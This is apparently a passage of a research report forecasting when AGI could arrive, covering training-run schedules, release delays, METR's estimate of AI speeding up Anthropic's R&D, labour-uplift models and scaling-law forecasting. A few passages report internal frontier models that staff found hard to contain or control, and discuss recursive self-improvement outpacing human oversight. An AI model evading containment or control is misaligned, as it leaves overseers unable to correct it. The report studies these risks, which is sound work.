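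This calculation is too strict for some kinds of advances. Training on human preferences and reinforcement learning on checkable problems were both post-training methods, so OpenAI could apply them to models it had already pretrained. A similar advance could arrive as late as the summer of 2028 and still be used. The early deadline applies mainly to new network designs and new kinds of pretraining data.

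Neither schedule leaves time to repeat a failed run. Repeating pretraining, post-training and testing would take six to ten months, so a developer that aimed for the end of 2028 could start again once and still finish before the end of 2029.

### Comparing these durations with real cases

Three to four months of pretraining is longer than most documented runs. The 51 hours Microsoft lost were a tenth of the total, so pretraining MAI-Thinking-1's base model took about three weeks. MAI-Base-2 took 38 days and Llama 3 took 54. Foreman also lists Meta's OPT-175B, which took two months, and BLOOM, an open model trained on only 384 chips, which took three and a half months.

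A developer could therefore save two months by pretraining faster, but it would need more chips. On the same cluster, a 38-day run provides only about a third of the compute of a four-month run. A company trying to reach a new scale with limited chips has good reason to train for months.

The evidence for two months of post-training is fairly good. The data for Microsoft's base model included books and journals up to March 2026, and Microsoft announced the finished model on 2 June. If the data included that material from the start, pretraining, post-training and testing together took no more than about three months.

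Microsoft could move that fast because it had started reinforcement learning on earlier base models. When a new one was ready, its engineers trained it on about a million of the older model's successful answers, then continued reinforcement learning from there. They used the same method to recover when reinforcement learning broke down, because going back to an earlier saved copy often didn't remove the fault. A leading developer can do the same. Four months is still a reasonable upper estimate for AGI, which needs training on far more kinds of work than the mathematics, coding and office tasks Microsoft used.

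The range for pilot runs has the weakest support. Microsoft AI doesn't give dates for its five generations, but the whole effort took about a year and a half, including building the team and the software. At the speeds it reports for 4,096 chips, each of the two 20-trillion-token comparison runs would have taken about two weeks. Three months is therefore enough for an experienced team to run several rounds of tests, unless the tests reveal a serious problem.

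Government access takes up much of the final stage. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Developers can run their own tests during those 30 days, so the stage could take one month. Allowing two months leaves time for more post-training if testing reveals a problem.

### Delay in building and delay in releasing

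AGI counts as having arrived once a developer has a working system, so government access and most safety reviews come after that point. Without that final stage, the developer has until sometime between late October 2027 and late April 2028 to get its training recipe ready. It would still need to run some tests to learn that it had built AGI, but it wouldn't need permission to sell it.

The US government has already delayed access to new models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a nominally voluntary system that has hardly been voluntary in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These interventions kept models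 from customers for a few weeks, but the models had already been trained.

Companies themselves also hold models back. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

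A forecaster who looks only at public models may therefore underestimate how close AGI is. The gap between public and internal models could also widen, because staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

A long release delay can still slow the building of the next model. A withheld model earns nothing from customers, and the training runs projected for 2028 and 2029 depend on rapidly growing revenue. If a company judges a model too hard to control for even its own staff to use, it also loses that model's help with research. Withholding a model from customers or staff for three weeks would hardly matter, but doing so for a year could leave the company unable to afford its next training run.

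### What a deliberate slowdown would change

The effect of a slowdown depends on what the companies stop doing. If they agreed only to delay releases, AGI could arrive on the same date but stay inside a laboratory. If they started no full training runs for six months, a system due in December 2028 would arrive around June 2029. The pause would have to last more than a year to delay the system past the end of 2029.

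Other progress could continue during a pause in full runs. If small-scale research kept improving methods three- to sixfold a year, six months of research would raise the effective compute of the next full run by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4, even on the same chips. That run would start later but have a better chance of producing AGI. A pause that also covered research would remove this advantage but be harder to enforce, because small experiments are easier to hide than a run that occupies a whole data centre.

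The limits on prediction error that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November would restrict pretraining directly but might barely affect post-training. A developer could keep making progress at the same prediction error, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. An effective agreement would probably need to limit capabilities or reinforcement learning as well.

It would also need to include most of the companies close to the frontier. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If only one company stopped, the arrival of the first AGI would depend on its fastest remaining competitor, and the delay could be no longer than the lead it had over that competitor.

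## Estimating how much AI is speeding up its own development

The projections so far assume that methods keep improving at roughly the rate of recent years, when people did nearly all the research. AI agents now write much of the code at the leading companies and run many of the experiments. If this is speeding up research, the three years to the end of 2029 could bring far more progress than three years at the recent rate.

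### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic for roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and records of training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

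Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would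 make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If AI caused 80% of a rise in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

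Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, said the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR was still willing to criticise Anthropic, writing that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

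### Could reasoning models explain the change?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. Anthropic's models may have started improving faster because Anthropic got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents for it, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration a year later.

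This fits the lower figure of 1.4 well, since a trend that includes every developer already contains OpenAI's acceleration in 2024. It fits the timing less well, because Anthropic's scores began to rise faster about eight months after it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still judged that AI was the main cause by October 2026.

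The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic's scores began rising faster because it moved late to reasoning models, their rate of improvement should increase once and then hold steady. If AI assistance is responsible, progress should keep speeding up as the models improve, and OpenAI should see a second acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but that its unreleased models make this hard to believe. That supports a lasting change in pace, which both explanations predict, so it does not yet favor either one.

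### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers work than about how fast its models improve. Its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but the rate varied widely by type of task. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

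According to OpenAI, the median researcher's daily AI use rose from more than $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. People still provided much of the direction. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

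OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the work that AI can't do takes up more and more of researchers' time. Suppose agents make 60% of a researcher's job ten times faster and leave the other 40% unchanged. The job then takes 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 of the original time, so the researcher works only about 2.2 times as fast.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

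A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that a major factor in its recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been referring to progress since October, or to faster releases rather than faster growth in capability. The October finding is better evidence because it is based on measurements.

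### Do the three companies' findings conflict?

OpenAI's figures are compatible with either of the other two sets of figures. An agent that completes half of its tasks might double the pace of research, or it might have little effect because it mostly does work that wasn't slowing research down.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind do disagree, because both tracked a capability index over time and only Anthropic's rose faster. But Anthropic may get more help from its models than Google DeepMind does, and the two indexes may contain different benchmarks. And if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic was catching up with an improvement that others had already made.

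AI may be contributing to progress even if the index is steady. Improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, so Google DeepMind's progress might have slowed without AI. The same problem affects METR's estimate, which compares Anthropic's pace with its own past rather than with what its staff could have done in 2026 without AI. Taking AI away from some research teams for several months would settle this, but neither company has done so.

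The evidence best supports the view that AI is speeding up its own development, but unevenly, and probably most at Anthropic. METR's figure of 1.9 is a reasonable central estimate for that company on tasks that are easy to grade, but not for the whole industry or for the messier work that AGI must also do.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The figure of two matters for Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects two things:

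1. Overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. Anthropic later wrote in its prospectus for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

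That is plausible, but the margin is small. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR mainly compares it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was slow for part of that period, METR's ratio overstates the speedup as the policy measures it. But the second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and METR's guess of 80% would easily meet it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

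### From doubled progress to labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the developer's researchers and engineers by much more than that. Cotra calculates the factor by which AI multiplies their speed, called the labour uplift, in three steps.

Suppose training compute and the gains from better methods each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If the pace doubles, two years of that growth happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold. Training compute still grows only threefold, so better methods must account for the other 27-fold, which used to take three years. Methods are therefore improving three times as fast as before. If they had been improving sixfold a year, they would now be improving 2.6 times as fast. Cotra gets about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share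 of it are both uncertain.

**Labour.** Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so Cotra assumes that

pace of methods = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a).

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. The weight a represents the importance of labour, and Cotra sets it at one half. With the same experiment compute, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

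Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, leaving harder ones. Companies used to make up for this by hiring and buying more compute. To hold a faster pace without buying compute any faster, they need labour to grow faster, so AI's uplift has to keep rising. Cotra therefore guesses that the uplift is about 10 today, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

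The second step is very sensitive to the weight on labour:

| Weight on labour (a) | Uplift if methods improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 98 | 243 |

The more research depends on compute, the more labour it takes to explain the same acceleration. If a is 0.3, AI must have made researchers 39 times faster to produce the acceleration METR estimates. That is hard to believe when agents fail at most tasks involving serving code, so if a is that low, AI has probably sped up progress by much less than METR thinks.

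The uplift estimate also depends on the acceleration you start with. Suppose the true acceleration is 1.4, as in METR's analysis of all developers, and AI caused 80% of it. If compute and methods had been growing equally fast, methods are now improving 1.64 times as fast as before. With *a* at one half, the uplift is then only 2.7.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that a point on the index represents the same gain in effective compute at every level, that hiring continued at about its old rate, and that AI helps mainly by doing researchers' work. If AI helps in another way, for instance by writing better practice tasks for reinforcement learning than people would ever have made, models could improve faster without such a large uplift.

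The third step is the least rigorous. Suppose a company has to double its staff and triple its experiment compute every year just to keep methods improving at the old rate. To keep them improving 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to grow about 29-fold a year instead of twofold. AI would have to supply the difference, so its uplift would need to rise about 15-fold a year. An uplift that began at 6 would have to pass 10 within about two months and reach 90 within a year. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how hard it is to maintain a doubled pace, and why an uplift of 10 makes sense only if AI became the main cause recently.

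### Why staff surveys can mislead

Cotra points out that a tenfold uplift is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. They answered by choosing an emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

People are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that software developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

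Even an accurate answer about speed can overstate the benefit, because people start using AI for things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needs one. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group.

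METR looked closely at seven survey respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also be skewed toward enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Anthropic's earlier surveys were worse. METR found that the one in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. When the company later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter test, which was whether Anthropic would be equally well off if it lost its AI but every technical employee could work four hours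 for each hour that passed. The essay called it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

Records of output don't rely on people's memory, but they are hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put the figure into several economic models, all of which implied an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. That result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

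So the staff's figure of 12 offers little support for Cotra's figure of 10. An uplift of between 2 and 10 at Anthropic fits most of the evidence, and the lower half of that range requires fewer assumptions.

### Does a shortage of compute limit the speed-up?

In Cotra's formula, enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute, which favours the case for rapid self-improvement. The usual objection to that case is that labour can't replace compute, because even a thousand brilliant AI researchers couldn't find out which of their ideas work without chips.

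Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. Cotra's formula has an elasticity of exactly 1. Below 1, compute sets a ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the formula becomes

pace = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute),

where each input starts at 1. If compute stays at 1, nine times the labour makes research 1.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour never quite doubles it. In that case methods could not be improving 2.5 times as fast because of AI. At an elasticity of 0.8 the ceiling is 16, and an uplift of about 8 is enough for 2.5. A modest difference in elasticity therefore decides whether the ceiling is already close or still far away.

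In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all research compute equally, the elasticity was well above 1, meaning that labour could easily replace compute. It fell close to zero when they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so that the same chips can run fewer of them each year. An elasticity that low would mean that extra labour achieves almost nothing without more compute. The data can't show which assumption is right, and they end before coding agents became useful.

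Two findings support the objection. In the Microsoft example from the previous section, small tests pointed to the wrong data mixture, and only very large ones corrected the mistake. When OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra model in August, the compute it devoted to them fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

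The reply is that better researchers need less compute for each discovery. They choose more promising experiments, stop bad ones early and catch bugs before a run starts. More efficient methods also reduce the compute that later experiments need. In some cases the bottleneck was labour. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas.

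METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This finding is some evidence because METR saw internal data on compute and experiments, but Anthropic redacted the details. The finding also covers only one year, and compute could become the main limit later, once AI has removed the others.

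### When the feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

Better methods produce better AI, which speeds up the search for better methods. Each improvement makes researchers faster but also makes the next improvement harder to find. This feedback loop accelerates on its own if the gain in speed is larger than the increase in difficulty.

Suppose the efficiency of methods doubles in four months, and that every doubling triples the labour uplift but makes the next doubling require 1.5 times as much research. With Cotra's equal weights, tripling the labour makes research 1.73 times as fast. Research speed therefore grows faster than the amount of research required, and the following doublings take 3.5, 3.0 and 2.6 months. The formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 30 months. Real progress would hit some other limit first, but it could become extremely fast before then.

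If labour instead has a weight of 0.3, tripling it makes research only 1.39 times as fast. That is less than 1.5, so the next three doublings take 4.3, 4.7 and 5.0 months. AI is still helping, but each round helps less than the last. Progress would eventually return to the pace that growth in compute and staff can support.

Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to say which case applies. METR's finding suggests that the loop may be accelerating at Anthropic, and it led several forecasters to move their dates earlier. But METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this might change soon. Until it does, people have to make many of the most important decisions, and the time that takes limits how fast the loop can run.

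This speedup could greatly affect when AGI arrives. In the slower compute projection, with methods improving threefold a year, effective compute grows about 730-fold by late 2029. If AI keeps methods improving 1.64 times as fast, as the weaker reading of METR's data implies, it grows about 6,000-fold, and at 2.5 times as fast, about 100,000-fold. By Ho and colleagues' capability formula, the difference between 730-fold and 100,000-fold growth is worth roughly four-fifths of the capability gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

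If sustaining the fastest of these rates required the uplift to rise 15-fold a year, as in the invented example above, the uplift would exceed 20,000 after three years, at the end of 2029. Research could go that fast only if it ran almost entirely without people, so well before then, either AI would have taken over the work of AI researchers or progress would have slowed again.

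## Predicting a full training run from smaller ones

A developer that can afford only one training run at a new size needs to know roughly what it will get before it starts. The usual way to find out has five steps:

1. Train a ladder of pilot runs, meaning a series of models of increasing size that follow one recipe.
2. Fit a scaling law to the results.
3. Work out which settings the full-size model needs, based on the best settings for the small ones.
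4. Use the law to predict the full run's prediction error.
5. Compare the full run with that prediction as it goes along, and step in if the two diverge.

Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss, which helps to keep it apart from errors in the forecast.

### Fitting the law

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

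Here L is the final loss, E is its lower limit, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited data. Fitting the law means finding the values of E, A, B, α and β that best match the pilot runs.

In this made-up example, a developer plans a model with 100 billion parameters and first trains four small ones. The developer trains each on 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the most efficient use of compute.

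| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.29 |
| 0.3 billion | 6 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.84 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.50 |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 2.27 |
| 100 billion (full run) | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.90 (predicted) |

The formula matches all four pilot runs if E is 1.70, A is 200, B is 490 and both exponents are 0.3. For the full run, the second and third terms are each 0.10, so the predicted loss is 1.90. The four pilot runs together use about 0.1% of the full run's compute, although in practice pilot runs use more because the developer has to try many settings at each size.

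The floor is hard to estimate from the pilot runs, because even the largest of them is far above it. A floor of 1.80 with a steeper slope also fits all four results to within 0.015, but it predicts 1.94 for the full run. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in real models. They fitted the law several times to separate samples of small runs, and the fits agreed well near the data but gave very different floors.

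A loss of 1.94 is only 2% higher than 1.90, but on the original curve, reaching 1.94 takes less than a third of the full run's compute. Even a 0.2% error in the loss corresponds to about 12% of the compute.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with using the same ratio of tokens to parameters in every pilot run. If the two exponents are nearly equal, the second and third terms shrink together, and the fit can't separate their effects. In the example, A = 300 and B = 244 would match the pilot runs just as well as 200 and 490. Both versions predict the same loss for the planned run. But if the developer spends the same compute on a smaller model with 200 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run, one version predicts a loss of 1.91 and the other 1.95. Pilot runs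 at several ratios would show which is right.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early success. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the full run began, it used this law to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI had built its training system to behave predictably at different sizes because tuning a model as large as GPT-4 directly was impractical.

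A more recent forecast is easier to check because it was registered before the result was known. The Marin Community, an open research project, made it for the largest model in its Delphi series. According to the project's model description *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself.

Such accuracy depends on the prediction method as well as on good pilot runs. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of predicting Delphi's seven largest runs from the 81 smaller ones. The standard formula missed by 0.149 on average and Marin's own forecast by 0.018. A machine-learning model that corrected the standard formula missed by 0.009, but it had the advantage of coming after Marin published the results.

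A developer can test its scaling law by fitting it to all but the largest pilot runs and checking whether it predicts those. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends doing this and repeating runs from different random starting points. It also shows that uncertainty grows with distance from the pilot runs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found in simulations that standard confidence intervals were too narrow to capture this uncertainty beyond the range of the data.

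Companies also choose which forecasts to publish, and a failed one is bad publicity. Marin's forecast deserves extra weight because the project committed to it in advance.

### Carrying settings up to full size

When researchers use a scaling law to predict a full run, they assume that it will be as well tuned as the pilot runs. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Training is unstable if the rate is too high and wastes compute if it is too low.

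The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed this with a simple image-recognition network built in versions from 256 to 8,192 units wide. The best rate changed roughly tenfold over that range. The widest network learned very badly or failed to train when it used the narrowest network's best rate.

This happens because each output of a layer is a sum over all the layer's inputs. A training step changes the parameters in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up instead of cancelling out. If a layer is 32 times as wide, the same step changes its output about 32 times as much.

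Maximal update parametrisation (μP) corrects for this. It adjusts the starting values and learning rate of each kind of layer according to width, so that one training step has about the same effect at every size. With Adam, a common method of updating parameters, the developer divides the learning rate of the inner layers by 32 when they become 32 times as wide. The developer can then find the best settings on a small model and copy them to the large one. *Tensor Programs V* copied settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for a version of GPT-3 of the same size, and tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining.

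A full run trains a wider model and also trains it for much longer. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings change as the amount of training data grows. Developers therefore need a further correction, and they don't all use the same one. If the data grows 100-fold and the batch size stays the same, Marin's rule divides the learning rate by four, while the rule that Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Universal scaling law* divides it by ten. The two rules are for different training methods, so both may be right, but a developer can't safely use one without testing it.

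Small models also need more careful tuning than large ones. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and found no visible scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings per size. The law was clear at 64 combinations and accurate at 256. As model size increased from 4 million to 134 million parameters, the share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% to 28.1%.

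Poor tuning of the small models can make a forecast too optimistic. It raises the loss of the smallest ones the most, so loss appears to fall faster with scale than it really does. Fixing this takes relatively little compute, because a single run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

### Watching for departures during the run

The scaling law predicts the final loss, but a developer four weeks into a four-month run wants to know whether the run is on course. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), by Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras, introduces a way to check. Cerebras trained a family of models called Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

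A loss curve shows how a model's loss falls during training. Bergsma and colleagues divided each curve by its final loss and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for models of different sizes then lay almost exactly on top of one another, which the researchers call collapse. Collapse requires the models to have the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same optimiser timescale, which is the share of the run over which the parameters average recent updates. Meta's Llama 2 models differed in some of these respects, and their curves did not coincide.

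If the settings are right, a small model's curve therefore shows what the large model's curve should look like. Bergsma and colleagues estimated the final loss of an unfinished run by lining up the section of its curve between 25% and 50% of training with the same section of the small model's curve.

This helped the team find a fault in a Celerity model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model's ordinary loss curve began to rise only after 90% of training, but comparison with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that it had begun to drift at about 60%, just after the job restarted on different machines. The cause was a numerical bug that appeared only when the machines processed data in batches of certain sizes. The team fixed the bug and retrained the model from a point before the drift, and this time its curve stayed close to the smaller model's.

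Such a warning could save the developer of a frontier model billions of dollars. If a $15 billion training run goes wrong 60% of the way through and the developer notices at 90%, it has wasted $4.5 billion and more than a month of a four-month schedule.

The method can miss a fault present from the start of the section used to line up the curves, because the estimate of the final loss would absorb part of it. It can also raise a false alarm. Some of the larger Celerity models drifted late in training because they did unusually well on their training data, while their loss on fresh text continued as expected.

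Bu and colleagues combined collapse with a scaling law to predict the whole loss curve. They used models with 1.2 billion to 4.2 billion parameters to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout training.

Detecting a fault early is still much easier than predicting one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and gave language models and statistical methods the first 20% of each. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means perfect. The best score on pretraining and fine-tuning losses was 0.66, but no method could reliably tell which runs would later fail. For example, a bug introduced by a restart 60% of the way through a run leaves no trace in the first 20%.

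### Loss does not show which abilities will appear

To predict what the model will be able to do, a developer has to relate loss to scores on particular tasks, and that relationship is much less regular than the scaling law.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. The details of a test also mattered. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one research group's experiments but improved steadily in another's.

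The models in these studies were small, and weak models score close to chance on many tests, so frontier developers may predict performance better. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its performance on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI also described a reasoning task on which earlier models had got worse with size, but GPT-4 did well.

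Newer methods have reduced the errors. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of public models instead of choosing a formula. The network's predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve.

Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues report that models trained on the same data with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their designs differ. But a developer can use this to infer a new model's abilities only if an older model has already reached that loss. The inference also fails when the data change, and better data have been one of the main sources of recent progress.

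### Are sudden abilities real?

Some abilities seem to emerge abruptly. Models below a certain size score near chance, and larger ones do well. If abilities really develop this way, pilot runs can't show what a full run will be able to do, and AGI could arrive with little warning.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score AI systems. The ten-step project described earlier shows the effect if it earns credit only when every step is right. An AI that gets each step right 50% of the time completes 0.1% of such projects, one at 80% completes 11%, and one at 95% completes 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

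Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of their scores to the probability a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 30%, up from 10% in a smaller model, but gives one wrong answer 35%, up from 20%. The larger model still gets the question wrong, so its score doesn't reflect what it has learned.

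Marin's researchers use this idea to forecast test scores in two steps. They first predict the probability that a model gives to correct answers, which improves smoothly even in models that were trained with less than 10²¹ FLOP and score near chance. They then convert that probability into a score, using a curve fitted to other developers' models.

But changing the scoring does not remove every jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite later work in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent". They also note that a curve fitted below a sudden change can't be trusted above it.

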